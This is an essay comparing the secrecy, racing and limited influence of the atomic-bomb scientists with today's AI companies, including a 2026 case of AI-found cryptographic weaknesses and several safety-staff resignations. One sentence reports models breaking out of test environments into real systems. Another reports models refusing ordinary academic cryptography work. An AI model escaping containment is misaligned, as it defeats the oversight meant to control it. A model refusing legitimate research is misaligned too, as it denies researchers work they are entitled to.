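On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot in Paris, warning that if fission released neutrons, it might lead to bombs that would be extremely dangerous in the hands of certain governments. He said physicists in New York might therefore agree not to publish. They had decided nothing yet, and he was writing only so that Joliot would understand a cable he might send in a few weeks. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy.

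Joliot had good reason to think that Szilard spoke only for himself and that Fermi would publish first. Weeks passed without a cable. Lew Kowarski, who worked with Joliot and Hans Halban, recalled that they "considered that probably the whole idea was abandoned". In mid-March *Nature* printed their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The three men believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, but only the group at Columbia was doing a similar experiment.

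### Joliot's refusal

The Columbia physicists finished writing up their own results on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. The next day they sent the papers to *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. A few days later Szilard, Teller and Fermi met in Washington to decide whether to hold the papers back. Szilard and Teller wanted to. Fermi thought that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said that this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's view. He arranged for the journal to delay printing.

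Then they learned of the French note. Fermi argued that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the most important number, how many neutrons each fission releases. He thought that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot would have to change his mind, because Columbia would know his results without him knowing theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

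While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends tried to recruit other physicists. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange results in manuscript. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support, and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold its future work. Even Bohr, who doubted that a bomb was practical or that the secret could be kept, drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to delay publication.

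The French team answered around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable" but came too late, because an American news service had reported in February that the Carnegie group had seen neutrons from uranium. This was a misunderstanding, since the group had seen only the few neutrons that the fragments give off some seconds after a nucleus splits. Szilard cabled back that this result was harmless. Joliot replied the same day that he had studied the question and wanted to publish now.

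Joliot probably decided for reasons other than the news report. Weart sets out several that his team later recalled. They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and they were right about the only kind that anyone had seriously considered, a mass of many tons of natural uranium. Industrial power looked much closer, and they needed to be first with their discoveries to get money for it. Joliot also believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and he doubted that every laboratory would obey an unprecedented pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Even if they all did, copies of the papers passing between four countries would probably reach Germany and the Soviet Union.

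The doubt about compliance was self-fulfilling, since it helped persuade the French not to comply. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more believable if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish, partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the experiments, and concluded that the news was already out. In fact, Szilard had told Goldhaber in confidence.

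On 22 April *Nature* printed the French team's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high and made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experimenting with uranium. In Germany one physicist wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office, which soon had a secret nuclear project. The French paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

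Weart judges that the campaign came very close to success and then failed disastrously. It did nearly produce an agreement, but one that might not have held for long. German scientists had discovered fission, and German physicists could have measured for themselves how many neutrons it released. An agreement would more likely have delayed the German programme than prevented it.

### What stayed secret in 1940

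When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the United States and the Soviet Union mostly kept publishing. Roosevelt's uranium committee was nearly inactive. In April 1940 Szilard could get no more from it than a suggestion by an admiral, attending as an observer, that the physicists censor themselves.

In February, Szilard had already asked *Physical Review* to hold back a paper of his own, in which he calculated that a reactor would probably work. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He knew that this hurt a young scientist's career, and he suggested that the committee create a fund to pay people who gave up publication.

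The most important secret concerned graphite. Fermi and Anderson's measurements showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite could serve as the moderator in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. This time Pegram sided with Szilard, and Fermi complied.

In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that reactors would make the element later named plutonium and that its nuclei would split. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard replied that a paper of his was secret, which implied an official effort to withhold papers. There was no such effort, but Turner asked the journal to delay his own paper.

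Before Szilard and his friends could organise anything more formal, *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson in Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and made neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had broken no agreement and had not seen that their work on new elements was related to fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested.

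The physicist Gregory Breit found a way to stop such accidents. He sat on a committee of the National Research Council and, on his own initiative, wrote to the editors of scientific journals asking them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee would release the harmless papers and circulate the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. It would eventually publish those too, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit, so nobody would lose credit by waiting. France was falling, and editors and leading physicists agreed. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

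| Result | What its discoverers did | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons per fission, April 1939 | The French team published it | British and German physicists alerted their governments |
| Graphite absorbs few neutrons, spring 1940 | Fermi and Anderson withheld it | German physicists measured it wrongly and gave up on graphite |
| Reactors can make a new explosive element, May 1940 | Turner withheld it | German physicists worked it out by July 1940; the Soviets learned it from spies in 1943 |
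| Neptunium, June 1940 | McMillan and Abelson published it | The Soviets did not notice the paper until 1943 |

### Whether the silence slowed Germany

Weart thinks publishing the graphite figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists measured graphite later in 1940 and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, perhaps because their samples were impure. They turned to heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and also works as a moderator. The world's main source was a single plant in Norway. Germany captured the plant, but the Allies repeatedly sabotaged it, and the German programme never had enough heavy water.

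However, according to Ord, Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly and published the figure in *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. They might have overlooked Fermi's figure too. But Fermi was one of the world's leading authorities on neutrons, and a conflict with his result would have given the Germans a better reason to check their own. Even with the right figure, they would have needed a great deal of unusually pure graphite. They also used an inefficient layout, with uranium in layers, until February 1945.

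The delay to the plutonium idea was much shorter in Germany, where physicists had it within about two months of Turner. Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on AI risk. According to MIRI's summary of the study, *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons*, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average, but this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. This seems right. The secrecy required little sacrifice and guarded against the possibility that the German programme would be much better run than it was.

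### Secrets and spies

From 1942 the Army guarded the American project far more strictly than Breit's committee could, but Soviet spies still penetrated it. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official, had already sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. In 1943 spies reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, supplied detailed documents on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by compressing the metal with explosives. By one Soviet estimate, spies supplied 10,000 typewritten pages in total. Historians often estimate that this intelligence saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

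Soviet scientists also learned from the secrecy itself. They noticed that the names of prominent American physicists had disappeared from the journals, and they guessed why. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the project that was supposed to leave out the most useful details. The first printing included a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials deleted the sentence from the second printing, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

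By then the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed the most valuable secret to every government, which was that an atomic bomb would work. Governments that started a bomb programme no longer risked spending a fortune on a weapon that might not work, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme at once.

Ord infers that even a group as well guarded as Los Alamos should expect its key ideas to leak between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He concludes that AI developers cannot build a very powerful system first and then use their lead to make it safe, because they would have almost no lead. The range comes mostly from the spies of one country, the Soviet Union, who were unusually good and found many recruits who believed in communism. German and Japanese spies seem to have achieved little. Ord grants this objection but still expects spying to work well. Even with the leaked documents,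 the Soviet Union had to build a bomb, and it did not test one until 1949.

### When withholding can work

In 1939 and 1940, withholding a result worked best when few groups could produce it, someone recognised its importance before publication, everyone who had it kept quiet, and nobody else found it independently.

A secret is harder to keep when more groups know it. Suppose each group has a 95 percent chance of keeping the secret and decides independently. The chance that all of them keep it is 86 percent for three groups, 60 percent for ten and 8 percent for fifty. In practice the decisions are not independent, and a single defection can undo the whole agreement. Once Joliot had published, for example, Fermi wanted to publish too.

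Recognizing a dangerous result early depends on having someone who looks at the whole field. McMillan and Abelson, though excellent scientists, did not recognize the danger of their own result. Breit's committee addressed this problem by reading papers from across the field, and it made compliance easier by protecting scientists' claims to priority. It could not stop others from rediscovering what was withheld, which limits how long any secret lasts, however loyal the people who keep it. A common enemy also helped. Lawrence agreed to censorship because he felt that the country was practically at war.

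### Withholding AI models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage a user typed. The company released a small version and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Two recent graduates of Brown University published a model of the same size in August, about six months after the announcement. They could do this because OpenAI had described its method in a paper and anyone could collect similar text from the web. The delay gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but it also made it easy to accuse OpenAI of exaggerating the danger.

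Since then the larger question has been whether to release models with open weights, meaning trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. A reader of Turner's paper in 1940 would still have needed reactors and chemical plants to use it, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights has the finished system, and its developer can neither take it back nor correct its faults. Limiting the release may not prevent this. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to researchers who applied, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

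Developers who keep their weights private can still sell access to a model and refuse particular requests. But this protects the public only from that model. If another company publishes a similar one a few months later, the first company has delayed the danger only by those months. Many organisations now train capable models, and they attract customers and staff by publishing or releasing their work, so the whole industry is much less likely to stay silent voluntarily than a few dozen physicists were. Governments may find it easier to control the advanced chips that training requires.

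### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Withholding is more promising for a specific dangerous finding, and a case arose in 2026. Cryptography protects payments and private messages with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the American government and restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics and were designed to withstand quantum computers.

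VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three companies, including Google, had been telling government officials since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, publicly urged an immediate move to the post-quantum standards.

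There are conflicting accounts of the pause. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. In *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, Constantin (2026) cited a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused work, and that the NSA was considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at their findings. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed the claim that it had asked for a pause.

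By the standards of 1940, the companies recognised the danger early. They looked for it before releasing their models and reported what they found. Only a few groups seem to have the results, but two of those groups reached them independently, much as Columbia and Paris did in March 1939, which suggests that others will follow. The companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Like the bombing of Hiroshima, their announcement showed rivals that the search would succeed, and it also ruled out some of the places to look. The government could hardly have avoided this, because few organisations would replace their encryption in a hurry without being told why.

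Keeping this secret long enough should also be much easier than in 1940, because it needs to last only until engineers replace weak encryption. No comparable fix could have made chain reactions impossible. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace weak encryption in their own systems by the first half of 2027, though other organisations may take far longer. Messages that an adversary has already recorded will stay vulnerable.

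Goldwasser (2026), who won a Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepted this kind of delay in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. She wrote that researchers should disclose carefully when a discovery threatens systems in use, but she objected to slowing the research itself because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her distinction is sound. Delaying disclosure gives defenders time to act on a weakness they know about, while pausing research keeps them from learning about the next one, which a rival may find first.

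Her argument is less complete where the research itself produces the means of attack. A model that is good at finding weaknesses is dangerous if someone steals it, even if its developer publishes nothing. That is a reason to guard the model and limit who can use it to find weaknesses, and the companies say they are doing both. The risk of theft supports a general pause only if theft is more likely than independent discovery, and nobody outside the laboratories and intelligence agencies has the information to judge that.

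### The price of secrecy

Secrecy conceals discoveries, but it also keeps mistakes from being corrected. The British also rejected graphite in 1940 because of a faulty measurement. Fermi's unpublished figure could have corrected them, but the Americans did not share it until later. For about two years, the Americans did not realise that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, which the British had understood. The head of Roosevelt's uranium committee received the British report explaining how to build a bomb and filed it away without showing it to his scientists.

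Cryptography depends on outside checking even more than physics does, because people trust a code only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, accepted that the safety concerns were legitimate but warned that restrictions could be catastrophic for public research in cryptography. Colleagues had told him that leading models were now refusing to help with ordinary academic work, including some they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argued that limiting the search for flaws could leave consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed. A middle course is to withhold only the dangerous results. On 30 November Anthropic published other findings, on the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards, which Goldwasser says pose no practical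 threat to systems in use. Breit's committee sorted papers in much the same way, but its members were physicists from several universities. If only the companies and the NSA do the sorting, outsiders cannot tell whether a paper was withheld because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing.

Secrecy also makes governments distrust each other. While the United States and Britain were fighting Germany alongside the Soviet Union, they were quietly buying up the world's uranium, and Soviet spies reported this in early 1945. Stalin's government learned both how the bomb worked and that its allies were hiding it. The secrecy damaged American relations with the Soviets without keeping the bomb secret from them. Something similar could happen with AI. VandeHei reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without explaining why it keeps this oversight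 hidden. If American companies pause their work on breaking encryption, Chinese officials will have no way to check, and they have good reason to suspect that the NSA is continuing it.

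## Racing, and how much say the makers kept

People who cannot see what a rival is doing tend to assume the worst. In 1939 and 1940 this led physicists who dreaded an atomic bomb to urge their governments to work on one before Germany did. They overestimated Germany's effort, and they later had almost no influence over how their governments used the bomb. Some staff at AI companies now give a similar reason for building systems they think could be catastrophic. They say someone will build these systems anyway, so careful people should build them first.

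### Why reluctant scientists joined

The reasoning is clearest in the memorandum that persuaded Britain to take a uranium bomb seriously. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, Frisch and Peierls (1940) told officials that the blast would probably destroy life across the centre of a big city. They had no information that anyone in Germany had thought of such a bomb, but all the relevant theory was in print, so German scientists might well be working on it. They argued that no shelter would protect people on a large scale, so the best defence was to threaten retaliation with a similar bomb. Separating the uranium would take months at best, so Britain could not put off starting until it had proof that Germany had the weapon.

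Frisch and Peierls did not expect Britain to drop the bomb. They thought radiation would kill so many civilians that it might be "unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country", a line the American Nuclear Society highlights in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. They also listed evidence that would show whether Germany was in the race: output from the uranium mines it controlled in Czechoslovakia, its uranium purchases abroad, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, the Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separating isotopes.

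Einstein's letter of August 1939 was more tentative. He asked Roosevelt to keep in touch with the physicists, help them find money and secure a supply of uranium ore. He did not ask the president to build a bomb. His evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines, and that the son of a senior German official worked at the Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments.

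Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in Liverpool who had left his wife behind in Poland, justified the work to himself in much the same way. In a later account, which Miller (2005) quotes in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, he said he had convinced himself that Britain needed a bomb only to stop Germany from using one, and that he never imagined his own side using it, "not even against the Germans".

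### Germany was not racing

In mid-1942, German physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take three or four years. Speer thought that was too late to affect the war, and the arms factories needed the metal and the workers. He let the physicists continue a small reactor project, which never achieved a chain reaction.

The Allies found this out slowly. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was small-scale research, but Groves wanted firmer proof. In November 1944 the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who was following the Allied armies with an American intelligence mission, read captured papers in Strasbourg and saw that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Goudsmit later wrote that when he told an officer how wonderful it was that the United States would not have to use its own bomb, the officer replied that if the country had such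 a weapon, it would use it.

Rotblat was by then at Los Alamos. He had doubted for some time that he should be there, but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. He resigned once he learned that they had given up long before, as he explains in an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. American officials nearly stopped him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons, according to the Digital Commonwealth archive's description of another interview. So his departure had no effect on the bomb, and his colleagues could not learn from it.

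Rotblat wrote in 1985 that the reason colleagues most often gave for staying was plain curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use the bomb.

Einstein had no part in the project because the Army refused him a security clearance in 1940, but he still came to regret the letter. He told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb. In 1954 he told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter was the one great mistake of his life, but that the danger of a German bomb had been some justification.

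Einstein probably blamed himself too much. As Ord recounts, the American effort stayed small for years after his letter, until Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had answered the MAUD report. He took the British results directly to Ernest Lawrence, and the two argued for the project in Washington. The United States spent over a hundred times as much in the last three years of the project as in the first three.

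### Whether they were wrong to race

The harsher view is that scientists who feared Hitler rushed to build a weapon that nobody needed against him. No other country had a large programme during the war. By Ord's count, the Soviet Union had about 20 scientists on the problem in 1943 and Japan about 100 researchers. Without a war, Congress probably would not have paid for the American project, so the bomb might have come as much as a decade later. Stalin would have been dead by then, and governments might have found it easier to agree on controls. The project also started a real race, because Soviet spies reported on it and Stalin's government felt it had to catch up.

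The milder view is that the scientists acted reasonably given what they knew. German chemists had discovered fission, Germany had many excellent physicists, and from 1940 it held the Czech uranium mines and the Norwegian heavy water plant. If Hitler had been the only leader with atomic bombs, he might have won the war. Even a modest chance of that justified a large effort to prevent it.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. The milder view is right about the decision to start. The estimate of a decade's delay is guesswork, and nobody could have expected the British physicists who knew that a bomb was feasible to gamble on German incompetence. But that doesn't justify how late the Allies looked for firm evidence of a German programme, when Frisch and Peierls had listed in 1940 what to look for, or carrying on unchanged after the evidence came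 in. Anyone who wanted to continue in 1945 needed a new reason. Ending the war with Japan was a serious one, but people like Rotblat had not joined for that reason.

The United States made a similar mistake about missiles. In the late 1950s, secret American estimates put the Soviet arsenal at several hundred long-range missiles as early as 1959. Daniel Ellsberg was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, and worked seventy-hour weeks on how to survive an attack by these missiles. In 1961 a new estimate put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. Governments also underestimate their rivals. Many American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade or more to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. Since either mistake is possible, it is worth spending a great deal to find out how far along a rival is.

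### Advice without a vote

Before the bomb project had properly begun, Roosevelt excluded the physicists from deciding what to do with the bomb. They could decide only whether to help build it. In October 1941 he told Vannevar Bush to confine policy questions to a group of six. Bush and his deputy, the chemist James Conant, were the only members with a scientific background, and both were administrators.

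Niels Bohr tried to change that from outside. After escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, he visited Los Alamos and concluded that an arms race with the Soviet Union would follow unless the Allies told Stalin about the project, though not the designs, before they used the bomb. In May 1944 he put this to Winston Churchill, who had little patience with him. Churchill said he would be honoured to receive a letter from Bohr but hoped it would not be about politics. Roosevelt was friendlier in August, but in September he and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and to have Bohr watched in case he leaked information to the Russians.

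Stalin already knew about the project from spies, though neither Bohr nor Churchill knew how much he had learned. Telling him that it existed would therefore have done less harm than Churchill feared. It would also have achieved less than Bohr hoped, since Stalin was unlikely to give up a bomb of his own in return for news he already had.

By the spring of 1945 the bomb was nearly ready. Szilard took a memorandum to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State under the new president, Harry Truman. Byrnes refused to pass it on. In June, Szilard and six colleagues in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, signed the Franck Report, which called for a demonstration before any attack on Japan. They predicted that another country could overcome the American lead in three or four years, which is about how long the Soviet Union took.

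The government asked the four scientists with the best access to it, the physicists Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, whether any demonstration would be enough. Officials had already objected that the bomb might fail, that Japan might move prisoners of war into the target area, and that its leaders might not be impressed. The four reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb*, 2016). This was the answer the government wanted, but in the same report they said they had no special competence in political and military problems. Oppenheimer admitted in 1954 that they "didn't know beans" about the military situation in Japan.

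Szilard then wrote a petition to Truman. The final version, dated 17 July 1945, the day after the first test, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing those terms, had refused to surrender. Seventy people signed it in Chicago. At the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, another version spread quickly until the military stopped it as a security risk. Edward Teller was supposed to collect signatures at Los Alamos but did not. Decades later he said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it, and that he was ashamed of this. But in a letter to Szilard at the time, Teller presented the refusal as his own decision and wrote that scientists had no special right to decide how to use the bomb just because they had happened to work out how to make it.

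The petition went up the official chain of command, as Groves had insisted. It passed from Szilard to Compton, then to Groves's deputy Kenneth Nichols, and then to Groves, who kept it until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

Szilard's petition probably would not have changed Truman's mind. The order to bomb went out on 25 July. The next day the Allies published surrender terms, which Japan rejected, so Truman could have said that he had roughly met Szilard's condition, although the terms did not mention the new weapon. The scientists also disagreed among themselves. In a poll of 150 of them in Chicago that month, 46 percent favoured a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, 37 percent favoured a demonstration elsewhere, 15 percent wanted the most effective military use, and 2 percent wanted no use at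 all. The first option was vague enough to cover dropping a bomb on a city. The episode does show that the bomb's makers could reach Truman only through an officer who wanted them to fail.

### How platform staff lost the argument

Employees of social media companies could argue with the people in charge, often with data, but they usually lost. Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on election misinformation at Facebook, copied thousands of internal documents before she left in 2021. She gave them to *The Wall Street Journal* and American regulators and testified to the Senate that October. In one document, from April 2020, an employee reported that Mark Zuckerberg would not widely apply a proposed change to slow the spread of false and inflammatory posts if it caused a material loss of engagement. Facebook did adopt the change for some political and health content. Zuckerberg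 said it was "just not true" that the company put profit above safety, and argued that advertisers do not want to appear next to angry posts.

Growth targets had an advantage in such arguments even when everyone acted in good faith. Staff who wanted a safety measure had to justify a visible loss of engagement by pointing to an uncertain benefit. An engineer could show within days how much the measure would reduce engagement, but the harm it would prevent was spread across millions of people and hard to measure.

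Competition made this worse. In March 2026 Marianna Spring and Mike Radford of the BBC reported on how rivals had responded to TikTok, drawing on more than a dozen whistleblowers and insiders. An engineer at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said senior managers had told him to allow more "borderline" posts, such as misogyny and conspiracy theories, to compete. "They sort of told us that it's because the stock price is down," he said, as quoted in OSnews' *Meta and TikTok let harmful content rise after evidence outrage drove engagement* (2026). According to MyJoyOnline's version of the BBC report, Matt Motyl, a senior researcher at Meta, said the company had launched Instagram Reels, its competitor to TikTok, in 2020 without sufficient safeguards. Internal research found significantly more bullying in the comments on Reels. Ground News' *Meta and TikTok Let Harmful Content Rise After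 Evidence Outrage Drove Engagement* gives the figure as 75 percent more.

Dublin People's *How Meta and TikTok turn user rage into revenue* (2026) notes that the companies denied wrongdoing and said they do not amplify harmful content. The engineer was also repeating what managers had told him, which is weaker evidence than a document. But nobody disputes that the race was real. TikTok was taking users from Instagram, whereas Germany was not building a bomb. The stakes were far lower, since the loser would have earned less money. Evidently, people will accept "our rival will do it anyway" as a reason even without a threat like Hitler.

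### "Better that careful people build it"

The leading AI companies make the bomb scientists' argument in a commercial setting. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, and it has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the two. It argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company takes part, and that a careful company at the frontier can study the most capable models, set standards that others copy, and speak to governments with authority.

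Whether a careful company reduces the risk of catastrophe by joining the race depends on quantities nobody knows. Suppose only the first company to build a very powerful system matters. A careless company would cause a catastrophe with probability r, and a careful one with a lower probability c. If the careful company enters, it has a chance q of finishing first, but the extra competition makes everyone hurry, which adds d to the overall risk. Entering reduces the risk only if q × (r − c) is greater than d. With r at 20 percent, c at 10 percent and q at one in three, entering lowers the risk by 3.3 percentage points before counting d, and a little extra haste would cancel that.

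The result is worse if several companies will each build such a system and one failure anywhere is enough. With the same invented figures, the risk is 20 percent with a careless company alone and 28 percent with a careless and a careful company together, if their failures are independent. Adding the careful company therefore reduces the total risk only if its research or example makes the others safer.

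In 2026 several insiders at these companies decided that the argument no longer held. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said the safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also said that colleagues who saw the danger continued because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

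Coxon's testimony is limited because he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the pressure would force it to. But he did give up money by speaking, since he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his OpenAI shares. He also thought the companies sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about each other and about China, the same kind of error the Allies made about Germany.

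Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe and was not clearly on track to have one. His admission weakens the careful builder's case, because c may not be much smaller than r. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

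David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at the start of October. He wrote that his colleagues were smart and well-meaning, but that the company had grown by trial and error and was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power stations, where layers of backup keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That week it had shelved the launch of a model that failed the company's own safety tests, which partly supports its reply, although only OpenAI judged the results.

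On 8 October Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, appealed directly to the staff. He granted that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack, but argued that their safety work was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the claim that America must beat China, or one company another, saying that none of them is prepared to build such systems safely. He also told readers that people like them were needed at LawZero, the non-profit he runs, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design.

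His advice is hard to follow if the careful people are the ones who leave. A company that loses them still has its chips, its models and its rivals, and may have nobody left who would object to a launch. Rotblat's exit is an example of how little one resignation can do. But Coxon, unlike Rotblat, did not have to keep silent. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, and four days after he resigned the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. The timing does not prove that he caused it, and public worry had been growing for months. Still, resigning seems most useful when the public learns something from it, while someone who can stop a dangerous launch may do more good by staying.

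### When the makers own the company

Oppenheimer could not have cancelled the bombing of Hiroshima. The government owned the uranium, the factories and the weapons, and could have replaced any scientist who refused to work. Scientists who objected to using the bomb had to send their petition through a general. The heads of the AI companies have much more control. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that they could in principle slow down whenever they chose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could decide not to train a model he thought too dangerous.

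But ownership also gives the makers a reason to want the careful builder argument to be true. The physicists drew salaries and had no ownership stake in the bomb. Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be record-breaking offerings, though OpenAI has said it will not go public this year while it works on safety. Amodei has described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a trap, in an essay that Quartz read partly as an attempt to position his company. Employees own shares too. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. They had far more power than the signatories of Szilard's petition, and they used it to reverse the decision of the board that was supposed to be able to stop him.

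Owners who want to slow down still have to worry about each other. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, and that Amodei asked for a waiver from American antitrust law so that the companies could coordinate. President Donald Trump has pushed back against a slowdown, and his administration does not want to lose its lead over China. In December, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed Amodei's latest proposals in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors.

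Such measures matter because a company that slows down needs a way to tell whether its rivals have done the same. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested coordinating a slowdown around perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Evaluators inside each company could help check these figures. In 1940 Frisch and Peierls could only suggest that someone look into Germany's uranium purchases, but AI companies that say they are racing only because their rivals are could agree to let one another check their work.

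## Separating peaceful from military use, and control by treaty

Checking on a rival is easier when dangerous work looks different from harmless work, but in nuclear technology most of it looks the same. Early in 1946, an American government committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. The group, which was led by the public-power administrator David Lilienthal and included Oppenheimer, concluded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that developing atomic energy for peace and developing it for bombs were largely "interchangeable and interdependent".

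### Why a fuel plant is most of a bomb plant

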